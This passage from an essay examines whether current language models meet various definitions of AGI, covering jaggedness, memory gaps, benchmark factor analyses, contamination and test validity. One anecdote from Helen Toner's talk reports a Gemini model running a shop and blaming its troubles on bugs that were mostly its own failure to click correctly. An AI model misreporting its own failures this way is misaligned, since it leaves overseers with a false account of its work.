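Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He thinks only the human mind is a black box, whereas Chen and his colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. The concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and nobody fully understands how their minds produce their behaviour. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistically predicting the next word fragment. In his view, this mechanism already explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To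 establish AGI, researchers would need to find behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

No machine could meet this standard, because whatever a machine does is the result of its mechanism. By Vannacci's reasoning, we would also no longer need to call people intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. But a mechanism and an ability can both explain the same behavior. For example, a pocket calculator can add, even though its circuits fully account for its answers.

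"Next-word prediction" also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It describes what developers trained a model to do, not how the model solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four professors who wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci concedes that the models' complexity makes it hard to retrace how they arrive at an output, but he doesn't think this makes them mysterious.

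Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Maudlin's objection prescriptive, meaning that it requires an AGI to be made in a certain way as well as to pass the test. They reject all such requirements and say that if a system can pass the test without being intelligent, somebody should improve the test. This is good advice for evaluators, but it doesn't answer Maudlin, because his look-up table would pass any improved test of the same type. A better answer is that nobody can build the table. Any real system has to produce good replies to far more conversations than it could store, which rules out the simplest way to pass the test without being intelligent.

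Maudlin's more modest claim, that what we know about a system affects how much its answers prove, is hard to deny, and some evidence suggests that it matters in practice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and often gave the same final ratings. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating. The final ratings alone would not have shown this difference, but a more detailed test of behaviour was enough to find it. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

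This can also make vaguer objections testable. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* suggests that intelligence is an inner state, an impulse to produce and resolve doubt. Chen and his colleagues would point out that nobody can observe another person's inner doubt. But doubt usually has visible effects that an evaluator can look for, such as asking for more evidence or refusing to give a rating.

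None of this is specific to the median, because anyone who thinks behaviour can't establish intelligence will be no more convinced by a model at the 99th percentile.

### A person who cannot form new memories

An illness could leave a woman unable to form lasting memories even though she reads, writes and reasons exactly as well as the median adult. She would remember everything she learned before the illness and could follow a conversation, but an hour later she would forget it had taken place. She would still score at the 50th percentile on a short reading test, but if she had to organise a building repair by email, she would lose track of it by the afternoon.

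People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, are real cases like hers. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to them. He doesn't think such a deficit means that somebody lacks general intelligence, and most people would surely agree.

Her case is about the best support a defender of premise 3 could find. If she has general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, and it seems unfair to require it of a model. But the defender then has to accept that general intelligence isn't enough to do most jobs. Altman described AGI as a median human you could hire as a coworker, and few companies could hire this woman without someone to help her. A defender who uses her case to argue that a model is an AGI can't also promise investors or voters that AGI will do what employees do.

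Todd, by contrast, has to explain why a gap that doesn't disqualify her should disqualify a machine. He could say that "AGI" describes what a machine can do, as a driving licence describes what a person can do. A blind person can't get a driving licence, but that isn't taken as a judgement on their intelligence. This answer is consistent, but it makes the word "intelligence" in the name misleading. Todd might not mind, since he would rather replace "AGI" with more exact phrases, such as AI that can automate AI research or do most remote work.

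"A Definition of AGI" implies a similar answer, because it counts storing long-term memories among the abilities an AGI must have.

For Chollet and Byrnes, whether the woman passes depends on what counts as acquiring a skill. Suppose somebody teaches her a new card game in the morning, and she plays well within half an hour. The next day she has to start again, so she will never learn a game that takes a month. She passes if figuring out something unfamiliar is enough, but fails if the skill has to last, even though her reasoning is the same either way. A language model that learns a game within one conversation is in much the same position.

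She might manage the repair if she wrote everything down in a good notebook and included a note listing which others to read each morning. Developers often give language models similar saved notes. If we count the notebook as part of her ability, we should count the note-keeping software as part of the model's, and we should state whether we are comparing each with or without these aids.

Maudlin and Vannacci would say that we know the woman is intelligent because she is human. Even people who reject their wider arguments can accept part of this. Before her illness she learned to read, held a job and found her way around new places, so we know which abilities she lost and which she kept. Her test score is only a small part of the evidence that she is intelligent. We don't have this history for a model with the same score and the same lack of lasting memory. So the thought experiment supports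 the claim that a generally intelligent being can lack lasting memory, but not that anything with her score and her memory gap is generally intelligent.

### One claim under six definitions

Aguilera Briones tried to find out systematically how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. He sorted published definitions into five families by what each counts as achieving AGI, and added a sixth position that sets no threshold. He then applied all six to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. He wrote the claim himself to represent a common argument. It sets a higher bar than the median adult, but has the same structure as the argument about the median person.

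| Family | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing better than people at a set of tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing people in most paid work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of ability | Position on a scale of performance and breadth | "Emerging", so below Competent AGI |
| Psychometric | Matching a well-educated adult across all the main mental abilities | Not AGI, because of gaps such as memory |
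| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Not AGI, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| No threshold | Nothing, since the choice of threshold is a value judgement | No verdict |

The claim can be established only under the performance family of definitions. Aguilera Briones also rated how well each family would serve as a public standard, using five criteria: whether evaluators could turn the definition into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies if a system must act on its own, whether it specifies a comparison group, and whether its meaning would stay the same over time. The performance family received "partial" for testability and "low" on the other four. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families did best, each with three ratings of "high" and two of "partial".

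He traces the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". In the psychometric family, this person is the standard for a whole range of abilities, including memory. The claim uses the same person but compares scores only on "many" tasks, which someone can choose after seeing what the models do well. The comparison can therefore be easier than the phrase makes it sound. "Median person" can mislead in the same way, since it suggests an ordinary person's full range of abilities but may refer only to that person's score on a reading test.

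Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, sorted them, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings. Nobody else has repeated the scoring, and when he checked whether a different grouping would change the result, he made that grouping too. He says that this is a plausibility argument and not a validation. The definitions also partly determine the result, since a claim about a selected set of tasks will meet a definition that allows any set, and a system with a known gap will fail one that requires every main ability.

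His verdicts come from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to the models of late 2026. The memory gap comes from a 2025 study. The low puzzle score, 24 per cent, was the best entry's score in a 2025 competition on the second version of Chollet's puzzles. Morris and colleagues first gave the "Emerging" rating in 2023. A newer model could change several rows of the table even if the definitions stayed the same.

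An advocate of the claim might reply that the strict families require too much, since a system that already handles most of an educated adult's paid work shouldn't need human-like memory or a talent for contrived puzzles to count as AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force, but says it is an argument for choosing one definition over another and should be made openly. It also depends on the system already doing most of that paid work, and by his own analysis the evidence for this was missing.

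The choice of definition has already had legal consequences. According to public reports that Aguilera Briones cites, OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft let OpenAI decide whether it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration, and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until the panel had verified one. In April 2026, for reasons they have not given, the companies changed the agreement again so that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

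## What jaggedness is and where it comes from

Current models fail the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions of AGI because of particular gaps, however well they score elsewhere. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives a more everyday example of jaggedness, in which a version of Google's Gemini ran an online shop. It sold some merchandise and then wrote a blog post blaming its difficulties on technical bugs, such as a publish button that did nothing. All but one of the bugs turned out to be Gemini failing to click in the right place, which nearly anyone who could write that post could do.

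*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris et al., 2026) defines jaggedness by comparison with people. A model is smooth if it is strong and weak at the same tasks as people, and jagged to the extent that its pattern differs from theirs. Suppose adults average 90 per cent on a spelling test and 30 per cent on a test of mental multiplication. A model that also gets 90 and 30 is smooth, even though its scores are far apart. A model that gets 60 on both is jagged, because it spells worse than the average adult and multiplies better.

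Morris and colleagues illustrate jaggedness with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. It scored 13.2 out of 15 on that year's AIME, an American maths competition, while the average competitor scored 6.24. On the first version of Chollet's puzzles it scored 41 per cent, while people averaged 64.2 per cent. AIME competitors are strong school mathematicians, so the contrast would be even greater if both comparisons used ordinary adults.

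### What it is confused with

Every person is uneven too. An accountant may find tax law easy and still get lost in her own city. Morris and colleagues therefore compare models with the average of many people, in which individual strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out. But the accountant would also look jagged compared with that average. To show that a model is more uneven than a person, an evaluator has to measure how uneven individual people are on the same tasks.

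Jaggedness is also distinct from inconsistency when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might give the right year for a treaty in seven tries out of ten. That makes it unreliable on that question, but people might not get the year right any more often.

A trivial rewording of a question can also make a model fail. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this one.

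The same mistake can have more than one explanation. In an old riddle, a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy", and the answer is that she is his mother. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, changed "can't" to "can", so there was no longer a puzzle to solve. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, still replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. A reader of Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, pointed out that o3 corrected itself on a second try. The same reader had at first taken the changed word for a typo, so people need to be tested on the reworded riddle too.

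An evaluator can distinguish unreliability from sensitivity to wording by writing one question in ten ways and asking each version ten times. Suppose one model gets every version right seven times out of ten, while another always gets seven versions right and always gets three wrong. Both score 70 out of 100, but the first is unreliable and the second is sensitive to wording. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help only the first model. Neither result shows jaggedness unless the evaluator also compares the model with people, both on this question and on other tasks.

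### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they require an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels difficult because people aren't very good at it.

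Moravec's paradox implies, as a rule of thumb, that old animal skills are hard for machines and recent human skills are easy. Language models don't follow this rule closely. Morris and colleagues cite the developers of GPT-3, who reported in 2020 that the model did well at complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple sums. Arithmetic is a recent human skill, and it was the first thing computers were good at.

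The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023). The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The researchers tested the idea by randomly assigning 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

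Some of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers expected to be inside the frontier. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected group of customers, plan how to sell it and write the publicity. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks on average, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent higher in quality. With GPT-4, consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task improved by 43 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the rest.

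The researchers gave the other consultants a task chosen because it lay outside the frontier. They had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading without details from the interviews. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

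The researchers picked this one task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a consultant's work was outside the frontier. It also measured people working with a model, not the model alone. Current models may well choose the right brand. The finding that has aged best is that many professionals, doing their own kind of work, accepted a wrong answer from a tool that would have helped them with the shoe task. Harvard Business School, where several of the researchers worked, highlights the risk of trusting polished output too much.

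### Why models are uneven

Researchers have proposed several causes of jaggedness and tested some much more directly than others. The best tested is tokenization. Before a model receives text, software cuts it into tokens (words or word fragments) and replaces each one with a number. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three numbers, so the model can't count the r's directly from its input.

In *Tokenization counts* (2024), Singh and Strouse changed only how the numbers in arithmetic problems were split into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 became 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 became 890 and 12. These groups don't line up for addition, because one number ends with a group of one digit and the other with a group of two. Writing the numbers with commas, as 1,234,567 and 89,012, lined up the groups, and the models made far fewer mistakes.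 The difference was smaller in the larger models. Tokens therefore cause some odd failures in spelling and arithmetic, but they have little to do with misjudging a company's brands.

Uneven training data is also a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of unofficial notes that shares its title with Mitchell's essay, reports an anecdote from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and people attributed the improvement to the model's larger size. According to Karpathy, GPT-4 improved largely because somebody at OpenAI had added a lot of chess games to the training data. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published the data. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the extra games and one without.

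The amount of training data alone can't explain jaggedness. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, yet ChatGPT 5.2 did about as well as native speakers in the Finnish Turing test. What a model learns from one language evidently helps it with others, but nobody can yet predict which skills will carry over.

Toner and Karpathy both emphasise reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The model attempts a maths problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times without paying anybody to mark the work. They can't do the same for business strategy, because it may take years to find out whether a plan was good. Toner gives the everyday example of planning a child's summer, which involves weighing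 up day camps, sleepaway camps, reviews and friends' plans. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that marks the result.

The timing fits this explanation. Mollick told Sana Labs, an AI company, that models trained to reason, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, were suddenly good at tasks that earlier models had been bad at. Long fiction, which no program can mark reliably, was still full of clichés and weak plots. But Mollick also gives a different cause for the weak fiction, which is training that makes models too nice to let anything bad happen to their characters. Developers also have other reasons to work on maths and programming, including plentiful training text and paying customers. Morris and colleagues suggest only that this type of training might make models more jagged.

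Tasks that are easy to mark during training are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so published scores will tend to come from the areas where models have been trained the most. A weakness at a task that is hard to mark, such as arranging a summer camp, could go unrecorded for years.

Another proposed cause is missing long-term memory. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick calls the lack of permanent learning a major source of jaggedness. Chatbots use saved notes instead, and *the future of everything is lies* explains that these are usually summaries the chatbot itself wrote. Missing memory obviously contributes to failures at jobs that last for weeks, but we can only guess how much until somebody tests the same model on the same long jobs with and without a good memory system.

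Some of the unevenness comes from the jobs themselves. Toner has a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University, which means using several awkward websites, following instructions that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call when those fail. A programmer can paste code into a prompt, but nobody could paste in all of that. She adds that a scientist's AI assistant works only with people who want it to succeed, while one that deals with the public or a military opponent will meet people who try to trick it. These are reasonable arguments from experience, but she doesn't test them. A new employee wouldn't know Georgetown's systems either but could learn them by asking around, so the explanation again depends on memory and initiative.

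Mitchell suspects a deeper cause. Her explanation resembles the embodiment objection, but she adds that people care about what happens and models don't. She thinks models' strange errors show that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours. The errors are consistent with this, but also with every other cause on the list. Morris and colleagues go further and say that empirical analysis indicates jaggedness is built into current designs. They cite a 2013 finding of blind spots in neural networks and research on abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Other researchers attribute that suddenness to the way the tests were scored. Neither the finding nor the research compares a model's pattern of abilities with people's, so the claim goes beyond the evidence cited.

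### Can a jagged system be an AGI?

In April 2025 Mollick suggested that o3 and Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI". According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where they worked. Mollick said he didn't know whether they were AGI without the adjective.

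The phrase "Jagged AGI" describes those models well, but a Jagged AGI is less than the argument about the median person implies. A company that hires a median coworker doesn't usually need an expert to find out which half of the job that person can do. A Jagged AGI is still important, but it is closer to a very powerful tool than to a coworker.

One of Mollick's examples shows how a small gap in a model's abilities can keep people involved. Researchers used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. The model screened more than 146,000 citations, was more accurate than the human reviewers, and did about 12 years of human work in two days. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, as reviewers routinely do. This accounted for less than 1 per cent of the errors, but Mollick concludes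 that the work still needed a human expert. An email account might fix this gap, since the model could presumably write the emails. Such a gap is weak evidence that the model lacks intelligence, even though it means a person should still supervise the reviews.

Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. If she is right, premise 2 is wrong to treat text tasks as a sample of general ability. Her claim is probably too strong, since models that are good at one programming language tend to be good at others. But she needs only the weaker claim that one skill predicts another much less dependably in models than in people.

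Toner expects AI to keep improving and to keep being bad at important things, and she thinks people should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive. Her view is compatible with AI eventually beating people at everything, and with great disruption long before then. She is arguing against people who extrapolate from AI's progress to the point where it can do any remote worker's job, and who take little interest in what happens before then.

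### Whether the gaps are closing

Distinguishing unevenness from inferiority resolves part of the disagreement. Tomas Pueyo, a writer whom Mollick discusses, argues that human ability hardly changes while AI is improving so fast that even its weak points will surpass us. A future model at the 99.9th percentile in persuasion and the 60th in planning would be extremely jagged but above the median in both. So Toner could be right that jaggedness will last, and the argument about the median person could still succeed. That argument depends on whether the gaps below the median are closing.

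Optimists point to a long list of weaknesses that developers have fixed. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. Maths was an example, and models improved quickly once it became an obvious obstacle. Another was making slides. Language models had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but they had to write code to draw each slide, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw the whole slide as a picture. On the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 41 per cent, well below the human average, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent, above the average. Scores on the third version of the puzzles also rose steeply during 2026.

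Some optimists expect the remaining gaps to close all at once, because AI that can do AI research could find and repair its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might do this.

Pessimists reply that developers are fixing individual weaknesses without fixing their cause. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this was fundamental. In the May 2026 post *On Jaggedness*, Coey says the gap between models' best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks.

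Coey's observation is weaker than it looks, because critics can drop each task that a new model masters and always find another to try. The worst known failure could then stay just as bad while failures became much rarer. The optimists' list has the opposite fault, because it includes weaknesses that developers noticed and fixed but leaves out the ones that nobody was working on.

A better test would look at tasks close to the one that developers fix. Suppose a company decides to improve its model at arranging summer camps. Before it starts, an independent evaluator secretly chooses some similar jobs, such as drawing up a rota for a shop or a seating plan for a wedding, and tests the old model on all of them. When the new model comes out, the evaluator calculates

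transfer = average gain on the similar jobs / gain on the targeted job

If the camp score rises from 40 to 90 and the others rise from 40 to 80, transfer is 40/50 = 0.8, and the company has probably fixed a general weakness in planning. If the others rise only to 45, transfer is 0.1, and the company has taught the model about summer camps rather than planning in general. The evaluator should also include some unrelated tasks, because a new model may be slightly better at everything.

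Even high transfer wouldn't show how many gaps remain. There may be a few dozen general weaknesses, which developers could fix in a few years, or there may be thousands. The evaluator could pay a group of ordinary adults to spend 100 hours looking for text tasks at which most people beat the model, and repeat the search with each new model. If the searchers find 50 such tasks for one model, 20 for its successor and five for the next, the gaps are closing. If they find about 50 every time, even after developers have fixed all the earlier ones, the pessimists are right. Each search would need new people, because anyone who has done one before will know where to look.

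## Why a test score says less about a model than about a person

A driving test takes less than an hour, but passing it allows someone to drive for decades, on roads and in weather the examiner never saw them handle. Premise 2 relies on the same kind of inference, with text tasks as the sample of general ability. More than a century of measurements supports this inference for people.

### What one score predicts about a person

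In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that psychologists have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many populations and cultures and with many sets of tests.

A correlation expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step, 0 if there is no such trend, and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Suppose adults average 50 points on a vocabulary test and 50 on an arithmetic test, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 20 on both, and the correlation is 0.6. If the scores follow bell curves, the best prediction is

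predicted arithmetic score = 50 + 0.6 × (vocabulary score − 50)

Someone who scores 90 in vocabulary will therefore score about 74 in arithmetic. This prediction is rough, since about a third of such people will score more than 16 points above or below it. But even before they take an arithmetic test, we can give them a 93 per cent chance of beating the median. If we didn't know their vocabulary score, we would put the chance at 50 per cent.

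Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains why all the tests correlate. Researchers often estimate g using the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among people. Krakauer reports that it typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of that variation. A person's g also predicts education, job performance and health.

Psychologists who doubt that g is a real ability explain the positive manifold in other ways. Every test may draw on many small skills, some of which any two tests share, or abilities may help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn history. An examiner can use the correlations between tests for prediction whatever their cause, but they come from data on people and may not hold for models.

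### A general factor for models

Krakauer treated models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. He collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those scores, far more than g, the general intelligence factor, does in people's test scores.

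Much of that comes from progress over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would predict vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, a model from 2024 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, which makes all the benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell to 77 per cent. The factor was still statistically significant, so models released at about the same time also tend to be strong or weak across benchmarks.

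The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a change between two periods. One factor captured 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from building ever larger models in the same way to using different designs and training for particular skills.

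That may be right, but seven models is a very small sample. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the periods. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them shrink and chance has more influence on their order, which alone can weaken a correlation. Krakauer gives a figure of 64 per cent for the period after September 2024, but it comes from only four models, and he accepts that he can't confirm a second factor statistically.

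He finds a further sign of specialisation in what remains after he subtracts the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are then negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one skill come partly at the expense of another. The arithmetic would produce a similar average anyway. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in his general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. The five remainders then add up to about zero, which means that some must be low when others are high. If they vary equally, their average correlation has to be

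−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their general level were also unusually good at advanced science, and those that were unusually good at school arithmetic were also unusually good at programming.

Larger studies have also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor captured 75 per cent of the variation. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that was, by one standard measure, stronger than the one usually found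 in people, but they thought the similarity of the tests might have inflated it. They called it artificial general achievement rather than artificial general intelligence, because the latter should also show up in tests of spatial ability.

The number of factors also depends on which models and tests a researcher includes. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that another 2023 study found: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

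### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the correlations to give each model a single score. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The method can therefore compare two models that have no benchmarks in common.

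The single score fits the data well. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, and the correlations are nearly as high between subjects, such as mathematics and coding, as within them. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate more strongly, because newer models tend to score higher on all of them, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase as children get older.

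Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weak, for their general level, at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

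The essay offers two explanations for the general component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Premise 2 holds only in something close to the deep world. In the contingent world, a model scores well in law and programming because its developer worked on law and programming, so those scores don't predict an ability that no customer has asked for. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger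 evidence, though even that is compatible with skills transferring well between tasks.

A direct test would be to write a benchmark for an unusual task and see whether the index predicts the scores. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention.

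### Better than other models, worse than people

Even a perfect correlation between two tests' scores across models wouldn't show that any of the models has a profile of abilities like a person's. Suppose three models take a reading test and a planning test. The median adult scores 50 on both, and people's scores have the same spread and correlation as in the vocabulary example.

| | Reading | Planning | Planning score predicted from people's data |
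|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model A | 60 | 10 | 56 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 | 65 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 | 74 |

Across the three models, planning scores rise 10 points for every 15-point rise in reading, so the correlation is exactly 1 and one factor captures all the variation. From these scores alone, a researcher would find a stronger general factor than people have. Yet all three models score above the median adult in reading and far below in planning. An employer who treated Model C's reading score like a job applicant's would overestimate its planning score by 44 points.

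The factor analysis can't detect this because it begins by subtracting the average score on each test. Adding 40 points to every model's planning score would put all three at or above the human median and leave the correlation at 1.

The correlation is still useful for comparing models. If a fourth model scores 81 in reading, it will probably score about 24 in planning. But we can predict that only because somebody has tested other models' planning. For an ability that nobody has tested in any model, we would have only data from people to base a prediction on.

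Putting people and models on the same scale can rank people wrongly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if each group were a model. With all the benchmarks included, the average human ranked above the domain expert in capability. The method estimated each benchmark's difficulty mostly from the models' results, and models had often done poorly on common-sense questions. Ordinary people had mainly taken those tests and done well, while the experts had mainly taken difficult science tests.

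Missing scores explain part of this. When the researchers estimated some of them, most expert groups moved back above the average human. But they also point out that a person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can presumably also answer a common-sense question about time or space, while models often solve the harder problem and miss the easier one. To get a sensible ranking, they removed eight of the 38 benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones.

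On the reduced scale, the best models passed the average human in late 2022 and the domain expert in 2025. These dates can't support the claim that models have passed the median person at text tasks in general, because the benchmarks removed from the scale were those whose difficulty ranking differed most between humans and AI. Most of the human groups also had only two to four scores each.

### Questions that a model has seen before

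A score also loses its meaning if the test-taker already knows the questions. A student who has bought a stolen exam paper may get full marks without being able to answer anything else on the subject. A model can have the same advantage if its training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect training data from the web, where people publish benchmarks, discuss them and post solutions.

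If a model's training data contained the test questions and answers, the model can answer from memory without the ability the questions were meant to test, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on other tasks. This contamination varies by subject, since old and popular tests are more likely to be in the training data. A model can therefore look better at some abilities than at others only because it has seen more of the questions.

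An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can write new questions and give both sets to people as well. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent right on the published questions and 78 per cent on the new ones. The 12-point drop looks like contamination, but people drop from 70 to 64, which suggests that the new questions are harder. A rough estimate is

effect of contamination = (90 − 78) − (70 − 64) = 6 percentage points

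This works only if the people haven't seen the published questions either. Even then, it doesn't account for new questions that closely resemble old ones. Training on a wide range of similar problems is legitimate, and may be what a customer wants. But the score then shows that the developer covered this kind of problem, and is little evidence of how the model would do on kinds the developer left out.

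### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tests with the same label can differ. It compares the scores of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that were all supposed to test mathematical reasoning.

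| Benchmark | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

Someone could cite the first row as proof that the model can reason and the last as proof that it can't. The scores differ partly because the tests differ in difficulty. But GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, and the model still did slightly worse on it because many of its questions require knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A low GPQA score might therefore mean that a model reasons badly or that it doesn't know enough chemistry.

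The opposite error occurs when a model finds a route to the answer that the test's designers didn't foresee. The 960-line program that scored above the human average on some IQ tests is a measured case. Guessing is a simpler route. If a model knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it will score about

40 + 60 / 4 = 55 per cent

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 55 per cent on average. Reading that score as the share of the material the model knows overestimates it by 15 points. People guess too, so comparing their score with the model's removes part of the error, unless one side is better at spotting which options look wrong.

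### How much a better test can repair

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that human exams have all these faults. Students practise on past papers and tutors teach them to eliminate unlikely options, but exam results still predict how people do later.

A student can't memorize every published question on a subject, so even one who crams usually has to learn some general methods. We also know that people's test scores predict what they go on to achieve, because researchers have compared the two. Researchers have had little time to do this for models, and by the time they finish such a study, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

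A broad and fresh test can partly make up for this, because an evaluator who samples tasks at random doesn't need abilities to correlate. Suppose somebody lists 5,000 text tasks, draws 100 at random, keeps them secret until the test, and finds that the model does 90 of them well. By ordinary sampling theory, its success rate on the whole list is about 90 per cent, give or take six points. This estimate would hold even if the model had no general ability.

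Nobody has a complete list of text tasks, and existing benchmarks favour those that are easy to mark. Testing a model on a random sample of exam questions, even new ones, supports conclusions about how well it answers exam questions, but not about how well it would organise a roof repair. The success rate also doesn't show which tasks the model will fail.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

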